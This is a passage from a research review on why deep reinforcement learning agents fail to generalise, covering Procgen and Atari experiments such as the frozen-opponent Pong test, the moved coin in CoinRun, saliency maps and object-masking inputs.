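Another experiment imitated how researchers had long trained agents on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level and went through the same sequence until the agent failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters shuffled the order at test time, so that agents met unfamiliar levels from the start, the scores showed that they had learned almost nothing that generalised.

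Most later work trains on a single fixed number of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows the usual protocol of training on the first 200 levels in easy mode and testing on levels from 200 onwards. This makes algorithms easy to compare, but results from one training size cannot show how many more levels an agent would need to generalise well.

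Changes to the network continue to raise held-out scores. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed one step in the IMPALA network. IMPALA passes on each filter's response at every position in the image. Impoola averages each filter's responses over the whole image, which keeps how strongly a feature appears but discards most of the information about where it appears. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on held-out levels, with 35% fewer parameters.

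This probably has to do with absolute position. Trumpp and colleagues tested agents trained on Bigfish, a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller ones, by shifting all the fish together across a still background. The original network's action probabilities changed substantially, while Impoola's changed much less. Impoola also gained most in games where the view does not follow the player. But the averaging also removes most of the weights in one very large layer, and the experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

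### The same task as pixels and as numbers

If agents overfit because images contain too much information, they should overfit less when they receive a few numbers instead. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used simulated control tasks in which a seed fixes the starting state and, in some tasks, the goal. They trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. Two of the tasks had both an image version and a numerical version.

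| Task | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part pendulum | 6 numbers | overfits with few seeds |
| Acrobot | pixels | overfits with few seeds |
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a cart | 4 numbers | no overfitting seen |
| Cartpole | pixels | overfits |
| Reacher: touch a target with a jointed arm | 11 numbers | generalises well |
| Thrower: throw a ball into a box | 23 numbers | overfits with fewer than 5 seeds |
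| ThrowerMulti: throw into the correct one of five boxes | numbers, including which box is correct | overfits even with 100 seeds |

Only Cartpole fits the simple expectation, and the comparison there is imperfect. In a related test with no added noise, the agents that saw pixels scored between 16 and 23 however many seeds they had trained on, while those given numbers scored between 90 and 146. The pixel agents' consistently low scores may reflect difficulty learning the task as much as memorisation. In Acrobot, both kinds of agent needed about ten seeds to generalise well.

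In Thrower, an agent can overfit even without irrelevant scenery. With one training seed, the box is in the same place in every episode, so the agent can learn a single throw and ignore the numbers that give the box's position, just as the replay policy ignores the key. Five seeds were enough to prevent this in Thrower. Five boxes and a changing target produce many more combinations, and a hundred seeds did not cover them. A compact input removes the nuisance inputs that the worked formula in the theory section depends on, but an agent may still ignore a relevant number that hardly varied in training.

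### What a gap is measured against

An agent that has learned nothing has no generalisation gap, so the size of a gap means little without a reference point. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure* (Keshari, 2026) proposes the score of random play as the reference point, measured on the same levels and in the same way as the agent's score. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps and tested each agent on held-out levels in two ways.

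PPO's policy assigns a probability to each action. At test time, a program can sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. This choice greatly changed the held-out scores of identical networks.

| Game | Random play | Action sampled | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

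In Miner, a digging game with falling boulders, the same networks scored 5.1 times as much as random play when they sampled their actions and about half as much when they always took the most probable one. This is possibly because an agent that always takes its first choice can repeat a failing move indefinitely, while occasional variation lets it escape. Keshari's follow-up analysis is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The explanation would also fit Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent without memory does best to vary its guesses when it is uncertain. In Fruitbot, however, agents did better with the most probable action.

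In Heist, the player collects keys and opens locks in a maze to reach a gem. Agents that sampled their actions solved about 29% of held-out levels and random play solved about 32%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Keshari then trained agents for 25 million steps. The training score rose from 4.42 to 6.94, far above the 3.54 that random play earned on those levels, while the held-out score stayed at chance level (3.00). The gap between training and held-out scores therefore grew from 1.54 to 3.94, although the agents had become no worse at new levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length may not account for the whole change.

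Published work seldom makes the action rule explicit. Keshari examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-type agents. Nine of these inherited the rule from other parts of the code instead of setting it in the testing code.

A policy trained with the observations blanked out is a more useful baseline than random play for judging what an agent takes from its input. Cobbe and colleagues trained such blind policies to set the bottom of Procgen's scoring scale. In CoinRun, the blind policy scores 5 out of a possible 10, so it reaches the coin in about half the levels, while random play scored only 3.28 in Keshari's measurements. In Dodgeball, Keshari's agents averaged 1.09 on held-out levels, above random play (0.47) but below the blind policy (1.5). Keshari's agents were trained for fewer than the usual 25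 million steps, which left them weaker, so their exact scores reflect short training runs.

### Exploration as a rival explanation

The explanations so far attribute a generalisation gap to a fault in what the agent takes from the image. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents also fail because they have seen too little of their training levels. An agent that settles on one good route never learns how to act in situations off that route, and it may well meet such situations on a new level.

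Their demonstration uses an agent on a five-by-five grid, with no pictures or neural network. During training, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner. At test time, it starts from a different corner, but the goal does not move. The agent is always given its exact position, and it keeps a table with a separate estimate of the return for each action in each square.

One version of the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The other picks the action with the highest value of

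Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a))

Here Q is the estimated return, t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried action a in square s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. The second also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the first did much worse there and its results varied widely between runs.

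The example is extreme because a table, unlike a network, can't carry anything over from one square to another. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a similar method for Procgen, called EDE. It trains several estimates of the return and steers the agent towards actions for which the estimates differ because of a lack of experience. With the usual images as input, EDE reached almost three times the median held-out score of QR-DQN, the method it extends. Better exploration also speeds up learning of the training levels, which may explain part of that gain.

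Exploration can also change what an agent learns from the image. In *Explore-Go* (2024), agents begin each training episode with random moves. In a small example with four training tasks, ordinary PPO played almost perfectly in training but did not reliably handle a new background colour. Agents that started with random moves learned more slowly, but they reached a similar training score and did significantly better on the new colours. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) gives a likely reason, similar to policy confounding. Along the best routes, the background colour can predict the right action, but from other squares the same colour goes with different actions.

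This remedy would only partly work in the key game. Random opening moves would make the replay policy fail, because five steps right would no longer lead to the key's column. But the wallpaper policy would still succeed, because the key stays in the same square of the striped level wherever those moves take the player, so the stripes still predict the destination perfectly.

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, applied the idea to imitation, in which a network learns to copy recorded play instead of seeking reward. People played 200 levels of two Procgen games, Maze and Heist. Some saw the whole maze, while others saw only the area around the player and had to search. The network received the full picture in both cases, yet it did better on new levels when it copied the people who had to search. The accompanying theory gives a bound on the loss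 from generalising to new levels that grows with

√(I / m)

where I is the amount of information about the particular level that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of levels. In this bound, halving I is worth as much as doubling the number of levels.

These results limit how much a better input can be expected to help. An agent can get the key's position from a list of objects, but not what happens in parts of the game it never visited. The results also make inputs harder to compare. An agent that learns faster from an object list may settle on its routes sooner and explore less, so part of any difference in held-out scores could come from the experience each agent collected.

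### Which cue the agent used

A curve of scores against training levels measures how much an agent relies on things that differ from level to level, but it doesn't identify those things, because a new seed usually changes many at once. Justesen and colleagues concluded that their Zelda agents had merely memorised sequences of actions. But agents that had memorised the look of the level would have produced the same pattern of scores, and the maze study shows that agents can memorise even with sticky actions. RandomMazes narrows the possibilities only because it has no scenery.

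Training on more levels also does not reveal a shortcut that the level generator builds in. After training on 16,000 CoinRun levels, the IMPALA agents had a generalisation gap of only 0.3 percentage points, but an agent could have earned the same score by running right and ignoring the coin.

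## Tests that alter the game after training

An experimenter can move the coin in CoinRun to find out whether an agent is heading for it. The same method works for any trained agent. The experimenter stops the training, changes one thing in the game and compares the agent's scores before and after the change.

The comparison is easy to interpret only if the altered game is no harder than the original. Even an agent that has learned the right rule may score less in a harder game. But if the game is no harder and the score still falls, the agent probably relied on whatever the experimenter changed. Moving the lamp in the key game is a fair test because it does not make the key harder to reach.

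### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Atari game Pong contains a shortcut much like the lamp. The agent moves a paddle up and down on one side of the screen, and the game's program moves the opponent's paddle on the other. They hit a ball back and forth, and each miss gives the other side a point. The game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's.

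The program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can play well by lining up with the opponent's paddle instead of with the ball.

Suppose the ball leaves the opponent at a height of 40 pixels and climbs to 100 by the time it reaches the agent. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle climbs too, so an agent that copies it is also near 100 when the ball arrives. If the opponent's paddle is instead held at 40 while the ball travels, the agent that copies it also stays at 40 and misses the ball by 60 pixels. An agent that tracks the ball is at 100 in both cases.

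Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this shortcut in convolutional agents trained with PPO. In one test they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, and the agents could no longer catch the ball. However, a screen with a single paddle never occurs in training and might confuse an agent for that reason alone. In another version, every object stays visible and looks the same as before, but the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

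This version takes some work to make because Atari games don't come with readable source code. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that changes games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. At every step, the toolkit compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is travelling towards the agent, the toolkit moves the opponent's paddle back to where it last hit the ball.

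PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. In a game to 21, these averages correspond to winning about 21–5 and losing about 21–8. Random play scored −20.1, so the agents had kept some ability to return the ball. New agents trained only on the frozen version reached 18.1, so the same kind of network can learn to play this version from the same kind of picture.

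Unlike wallpaper, the opponent's paddle is useful information, because an agent wins points by hitting the ball where the opponent isn't. Blanking out the paddle would remove that information along with the shortcut. The 2024 study that found the shortcut used agents called SCoBots, which choose actions with a human-readable decision tree based on a list of objects and the relations between them, such as distances and speeds. Delfosse and colleagues removed only the distance between the two paddles from the available relations. The agents then had to use the ball, and their play no longer depended on the opponent's paddle in the same way.

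### Earlier tests with game modes and unfamiliar positions

Researchers had begun altering Atari games several years earlier. Many of the original cartridges had several modes and difficulty settings, which their designers added to keep human players interested. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN agents on the default setting of four games and tested them on nine other settings. They also trained new agents on each of the nine to show what score was achievable.

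In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. One mode uses the same graphics as the default mode, but some cars speed up and slow down. Agents trained on the default mode scored 15.8 in this mode, compared with 29.9 for agents trained in it. In Space Invaders with shields that slide from side to side, the corresponding scores were 259 and 754.

In one of the harder Freeway settings, agents trained in the default mode scored 0.1, and new agents trained on that setting scored 0.0. The low score there is therefore not evidence of poor generalisation. Most of the nine settings make the game harder in some way, so they give better evidence that DQN's skill is narrow than they do about what that skill relies on.

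Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made much smaller changes in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the game Amidar so that an experimenter can edit its underlying state directly. The player runs along the lines of a grid, avoiding five enemies and earning points for each line segment when it first covers it. Filling in a single segment before the start cut a trained agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it brought the level slightly nearer to completion.

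That result helps to distinguish memorised button presses from memorised responses to the picture. The enemies in the rebuilt game moved on a fixed timetable, so a policy that replayed its usual button presses would have taken its usual route and lost only the points for the filled segment. The agent lost far more, so its actions must have depended on the picture. When Witty and colleagues filled between one and four segments, or started the player somewhere new, the agent mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had covered a single segment. Its last layer also represented these boards very differently from those it had seen in training.

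Other tests put the agent in positions it could have reached but normally didn't. Either a person or another agent played the first few hundred steps, or the agent itself made 10 or 20 random moves partway through a game. In both these positions and the edited ones, the agent consistently overestimated the return it would get. Its episodes were shorter from the edited positions than from the reachable ones.

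Performance on edited boards fell slightly with longer training, but nearly doubled when every training episode started with 50 random actions. This fits the later findings about exploration.

### Comparing agents with people

An experimenter who believes that a change makes a game easier can check by asking people to play it. *HackAtari* reports such a test, in which at least three people per game practised on the original version and then played both. The table gives their average scores.

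| Game and change | Agent, original | Agent, altered | New agent trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: cars all at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
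| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The agents did worse after every change, while people did better after all but one. Some of the human improvements, including the one in Pong, are too small to mean much with so few players. People played the original Pong poorly and scored about the same as the agents on the altered version. The evidence for a shortcut is that the agents lost a lead of about 30 points over people when the opponent froze.

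Blüml and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2025, with 15 games and one variation of each. Their human players trained on the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then improved on most variations. The agents generally got worse, and IMPALA agents lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 games. Some of the failures look absurd to a human player, such as agents failing to cross the road in Freeway when none of the cars is moving.

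Agents that received objects instead of pixels were more robust to changes of colour, as one would expect if their input leaves colour out, but most of them failed when the objects behaved differently. An agent can still follow the opponent's paddle if its input lists the paddle's position. The SCoBots, which use relations between objects, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games.

The size of the human sample is slightly uncertain. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text also gives the number as 134. Blüml and colleagues posted the preprint in May 2025 and have not revised it, so the discrepancy remains, but six people more or fewer would hardly change the conclusion.

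To compare games with different scoring scales, these studies measure how much of an agent's advantage over random play survives. The performance change is

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

where S is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts refer to the modified and original games. A value of 0 means that the advantage is unchanged, and −1 means that it has gone. In Pong, taking −20.1 as the random score in both versions, the agents' advantage falls from 36.1 to 7.5. Their PC is about −0.79. For the human players it is about +0.23.

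Memory editing can change only what the console keeps in memory. The ladders in Kangaroo, for example, have fixed positions in the program, so HackAtari can't move them. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, therefore rewrote 45 Atari games as new code that experimenters can edit directly. They trained PPO agents on the pixels of 15 of these games and tested them on many variations, most of which lowered the agents' scores. In several games, redrawing the objects or simplifying the task was enough to lower scores.

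Two of the test settings may have made the agents look more brittle than they were. The agents always took their most probable action, and Keshari's experiments with Procgen suggest that this can leave an agent stuck repeating a failing move. *JAXtari* also left sticky actions off, so the agents could rely more on memorised sequences. The lower scores show that the agents depended on details of the original games, but don't by themselves show whether those details were pictures, objects or timings.

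### Whether an altered game is simpler or only unfamiliar

A critic could object that a game made simpler by these tests is not necessarily familiar to the agent. A frozen opponent may make Pong easier to win, but the agent has never seen one. Nothing in its training showed that it should follow the ball when the opponent's paddle doesn't move with it.

The human scores answer part of this objection, because they show that a player who already understands the game can apply that understanding to most of the altered versions without relearning it. If the variations were harder in themselves, people should have done worse, as they did in one-armed Boxing. A lower score is expected there because fighting with one arm is harder, whatever cues the player relies on.

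People and agents didn't take the test on equal terms. In the 2025 study, people always played the altered version last, after extra practice, and the sample instruction page described the change. They also already knew how balls, roads and ladders usually work. Blüml and colleagues can reasonably conclude that the agents adapt far less well than people do. But the human data can't show that an agent could have learned the right rule from the original game alone, because two rules may earn the same reward there.

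Training new agents on the altered games provides another check, with more mixed results. In Pong, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, the new agents did about as well as agents had done on the original games. These altered versions were learnable, so the failures of agents trained on the original games reflect what those agents had learned. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the original Ms. Pac-Man agents were following remembered patterns instead of navigating.

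In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents newly trained on the altered games scored zero. The player's goal in Kangaroo is to climb to the top and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys also earns points. Without monkeys or coconuts, the climb is safe, and people completed it easily because they knew where to go. PPO agents never received the reward for finishing, so they had nothing to learn from. When an agent trained on the original game scores zero on the altered one, the cause could therefore be either a misleading cue or a failure to explore.

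Removing danger made learning harder in Amidar too. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on boards with some enemies missing, and it earned only 14% of the reward that the standard agent earned on the ordinary board. Agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77%, and those trained from new starting positions earned 90%. Since agents can learn to play those two kinds of board, the standard agent's collapse on them is better evidence of memorisation than any fall in its score after enemies disappear.

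Some changes do not test generalisation. *JAXtari* warns that a modification may alter the objective or the best strategy, and its own catalogue has clear examples. One version of Bank Heist deducts 500 points for blowing up a police car, which the original game rewards. An agent that keeps using dynamite is following a rule that was correct during training, and it has no chance to learn the new one in a zero-shot test. A version of Beam Rider covers two thirds of the screen with fog, which removes information that any player would need.

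Freezing the opponent in Pong avoids these problems. The aim and controls stay the same, all the objects remain visible, and both people and newly trained agents can play the altered game at least as well as the original.

### A coin that never moved in training

Moving the coin in CoinRun is an equally clean test. Agents that always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level in training run past it when it is placed elsewhere, even if they trained on a very large number of levels.

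*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this behaviour, used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. When the coin was moved, the trained agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent can pick it up by accident. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept running to the right when it missed it. Its small lead over the baseline may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

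Langosco and colleagues estimated the number of accidental pick-ups differently, by counting how often the agent would have run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. Seeing the coin seems to have influenced them, though too little to make them turn back for it.

Varying the coin's position is much more effective than adding levels with the coin always in the same place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level. The training positions covered only a small part of the test range, but they varied enough that going to the coin worked better than running to the end. But the experimenter has to think of the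 right variation beforehand.

### What saliency maps can and cannot settle

Instead of altering the game, researchers can examine the network with a saliency map, also called an importance map, which colours each part of the picture according to how strongly it affects the network's output. Some methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others blur or cover a patch and measure the effect.

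In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would use. But Delfosse and colleagues found that agents with such maps couldn't catch the ball once the opponent had disappeared from view.

The map is compatible with this failure because it shows which parts of the screen affect the network's output, but not how the network uses them. One agent might use the ball only to judge when a shot is coming and use the opponent's paddle to decide where to stand. Another might stand where the ball will arrive and use the opponent's paddle only for aiming. The two could produce the same map because both objects affect each agent's output. Freezing the opponent distinguishes them, since only the first agent relies on the opponent's paddle to decide where to stand.

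Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested researchers' interpretations of saliency maps by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, observers had seen the maps light up around a tunnel through the bricks and taken this as a sign that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the bright area should appear wherever the tunnel is. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the pattern of bricks sideways, the bright area did not reliably move with the tunnel. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations by intervening in the game.

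A saliency map can still help an experimenter choose what to change in the game. If the map for Pong had shown a bright patch on the scoreboard, the experimenter would know to change the scoreboard next. But an agent can attend to the right objects and still have learned the wrong relation between them, so an experimenter who relied on the map alone would have missed the Pong shortcut.

### How varied levels change what a network represents

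In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) grouped the responses in one layer of a CoinRun network into a small number of features and mapped which parts of the game activated each one. Several features corresponded to recognisable things, including coins, enemies and spinning saws. To check these labels, they edited the network so that it no longer responded to a particular hazard. The edited agent failed more often because of that hazard, which is stronger evidence for the label than a matching map alone.

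Hilton and colleagues then trained separate networks on different numbers of levels and judged how many of each network's features a person could interpret. Networks trained on more levels had more interpretable features and generalised better. From this, they proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features arise when the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction, and generally don't arise otherwise.

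The mechanism is plausible. As the number of levels grows, fewer accidental details of the scenery help the agent, but saws are dangerous in every level, so a feature that responds to saws in general becomes more useful. The evidence is limited because people had to judge which features were interpretable, and the experiment covered only one game. Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis far from proven.

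The phrase "at the relevant level of abstraction" also matters for the test with the moved coin. The hundred thousand training levels vary greatly in their platforms and enemies, but the coin is always at the end. Training can produce a clear coin feature without a policy that seeks the coin, because the agent might use the feature only to recognise that the end is near. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, the recognition part would then contain the information, and the fault would lie in the decision part.

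### Why an easy cue can beat a better one

The diversity hypothesis concerns which features survive as levels vary, but it leaves open which of two surviving cues a network will use more. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using classification tasks. They distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily the network can extract it from the input.

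The researchers generated artificial data with two cues and varied each cue's predictivity and availability independently. They then compared the networks' reliance on each cue with that of an ideal classifier, which would weigh cues only by how well they predict. Networks often relied too heavily on the more available cue even when the other predicted better. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function produced it. In images, properties such as a cue's size affected its availability.

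A simplified version of Pong shows how availability can influence learning when both cues predict perfectly. Suppose a linear model has to output the height x of the ball. It receives one input from the ball, equal to x, and one from the opponent's paddle, equal to ax, where a is larger than 1 because the paddle produces a stronger signal. Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm fit, with a weight of 1/(1 + a²) on the ball and a/(1 + a²) on the paddle. The paddle then supplies

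a² / (1 + a²)

of the output. If its signal is three times as strong, that is 90%. In the earlier example, where the ball arrives at 100 and the opponent stays frozen at 40, the model would send the agent to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, well short of the ball.

If the paddle followed the ball even slightly imperfectly, this linear model would eventually shift to relying on the ball, because only one set of weights would then minimise its error. The nonlinear networks that Hermann and colleagues studied did not make this shift as reliably.

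Availability may therefore help explain the real Pong shortcut, because the ball covers only a few pixels of the shrunken screen, while the paddle covers several times as many. This is still a guess, since the Pong experiments did not vary the ball's size, and results from classification may not carry over to an agent that collects its own data. Training agents with a larger ball and then freezing the opponent would test the explanation directly.

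## Comparisons of masked and layered images

To test whether agents rely on one part of the screen, an experimenter can hide that part before training and see whether the agents do better on new levels. The simplest version covers one small patch.

### Hiding the timer in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to play Sonic, rewarding them for moving horizontally through a level. The agents trained on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, and the experimenters then scored them from various starting positions on 11 new levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, so the experimenters trained another agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it also reached 5,000.

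That agent could not see Sonic, the ground or any enemy. But the training levels always play out the same way, so the agent could choose each action from the timer alone. A high training score is therefore no evidence that an agent uses the rest of the picture. The result doesn't show how much an agent relies on the timer when it can see the whole screen.

When the scoreboard was blacked out during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so these gains are probably real, but they were only 8% and 11%. The saliency maps had also highlighted clouds and textures, which stayed on the screen.

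An agent can also use other cues in place of a timer. If someone covered the step counter in the key game, an agent could still go right to the sixth column and then up, because the player's position shows when to turn.

### Adding object layers in Frostbite

An experimenter can also add information about the objects in an image instead of hiding part of it. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Lake, 2020) did this with the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding hazards. The study used Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. Some agents received only the usual pixels, while others also received hand-engineered layers marking where each type of object was.

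The layers raised Rainbow's score substantially. A layer marks an object the same way whatever the background colour, while the object's contrast in an ordinary image depends on the background.

Davidson and Lake wrote the rules that produced the layers, so these agents did not have to find the objects themselves. The experiment therefore measures what an agent gains from being given the objects. The original pixels also remain in the input, so an agent can still use any misleading detail of the scenery.

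### Four ways to mask an Atari screen

The OCCAM method (Object-Centric Attention via Masking) also removes the scenery. A program first finds the objects on the screen and the rectangle enclosing each one. OCCAM then builds one of four inputs from these rectangles.

| Input | What the network receives | What the input deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Object masks | the original pixels inside each rectangle, on black | the background |
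| Binary masks | a white rectangle for every object, on black | the background, and each object's colour, texture and type |
| Class masks | a rectangle in one fixed shade for each type of object | the background, and each object's own colour and texture |
| Planes | a separate black-and-white image for each type of object | the same as class masks, but types no longer share an image |

In the key game, all four inputs would remove the wallpaper and, if the program counted the lamp as an object, keep the lamp. The binary mask would show the player, the key and the lamp as three identical white squares. An agent could still find the key in training, because it would be the lower of two stacked squares. But with the lamp in the opposite corner, nothing in the binary mask would distinguish it from the key, while class masks and planes would still distinguish the two.

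Training with planes is slower because the input grows with the number of object types. It took 6 to 10 hours per game, compared with about 2 to 4 hours for the other image inputs.

OCCAM's developers trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three training runs for each input. They also trained agents on ordinary pixels and on an object list. They tested every agent, without further training, in the original games and in versions altered with HackAtari. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad games.

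### Changes of colour

Masks should help most when only the appearance of a game changes. The table gives the scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 97.4 → 96.9 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Breakout: redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 |
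| Freeway: all cars black | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 32.4 → 32.6 | 33.2 → 33.3 |
| River Raid: second colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 |

Agents using the three inputs that delete colour lost almost no performance. Agents using object masks, which keep the objects' colours, did worse in three of the four games. In Freeway, the mask agents lost slightly more than the pixel agents. Removing only the background therefore does not prevent an agent from depending on what the objects look like.

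In River Raid, however, the agents with object masks kept nearly all of their score, while the pixel agents lost 95% of theirs. The pixel agents may have depended on the contrast between the objects and the scenery, which changes much less when the background is black.

A robust input would be of little use if agents played the original games poorly with it. In those games, masked agents generally matched or beat pixel agents, although agents given object masks scored lower in Bank Heist, with 876 points against 1,177. Frostbite offers no useful comparison because every PPO agent averaged between 46 and 63 points, whatever its input, while a DQN agent trained on ordinary pixels averaged 2,409. The gain that Davidson and Lake found with Rainbow evidently depends on an algorithm that can learn the game.

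### The frozen opponent in Pong

Freezing the opponent in Pong is a harder test for masks because the misleading cue, the opponent's paddle, is an object that all four masks still show. The developers ran the test with sticky actions and, as in their main results, without them.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent | Frozen opponent, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 | −7.06 |
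| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 12.06 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 11.56 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 2.62 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 16.88 |
| Object list | 21.00 | −21.00 | −19.25 |

All the agents played ordinary Pong perfectly, so these differences don't show up in their scores there. The four masks beat plain pixels in both versions of the test, but object masks were clearly best without sticky actions and planes were best with them.

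The results without sticky actions are also quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 20 for binary masks and from −1 to 20 for planes. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the intervals are probably wide because some runs learned to follow the ball and others the paddle. The evidence supports a benefit from masking in Pong but doesn't establish which mask is best.

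Agents that used the object list lost every point, even though the list contains no scenery. Removing the background is therefore not enough to remove the shortcut. Part of the problem may be how such lists give positions. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found that coordinates measured from a fixed corner of the screen make agents fragile.

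The OCCAM paper suggests that the difference comes from the convolutional network, which favours what is near the point of contact. When the ball reaches the agent's paddle, the two are side by side, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. Small filters would respond more readily to the ball and the agent's paddle because they are close together. An object list does not favour nearby objects in this way, because it gives the opponent's position in the same form as the ball's.

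This hypothesis does not explain why the agents trained on plain pixels, which also used a convolutional network, still followed the opponent's paddle. For it to hold, the scenery would have to interfere with the preference for nearby objects, but Pong has very little scenery. The learning algorithm also matters. An agent trained on plain pixels with C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, scored 18.00 against the frozen opponent, though only 1.25 with sticky actions.

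Another possibility is that a mask changes how strongly each object registers in the network. In the earlier linear model of Pong, where the ball arrives at 100 and the opponent is frozen at 40, the paddle's stronger signal sent the agent to 46. If a mask made the two signals equally strong, the paddle's share would fall to half, and the output would be

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

The agent would come closer but still miss the ball by 30 pixels. Deleting the opponent's paddle would reduce its share to zero. This would be easy with planes, since the paddle has its own image, but the agent could then no longer aim away from the opponent.

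### When objects behave differently

Masks did not help in Freeway when the cars behaved differently. In one version, all the cars stand still at the edge of the picture, so the chicken can walk across without dodging them. Agents that had scored about 32 or 33 in the ordinary game scored 7.3 with pixels, 5.1 with class masks, 7.8 with planes and zero with object or binary masks.

In another version, the cars repeatedly stop and start. Scores ranged from 10.6 to 12.9 across the pixel and masked inputs. Masks preserve the cars, but a cleaner view of them does not correct a policy that depends on how they usually move.

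Some of this loss may come from how the developers ran the test. With sticky actions, the scores in the stop-and-start version rose to between 18.5 and 20.5. A little randomness may have freed stuck agents, as in Keshari's Procgen tests. Even so, the masked agents did no better than the pixel agents.

### Deleted scenery that the agent needed

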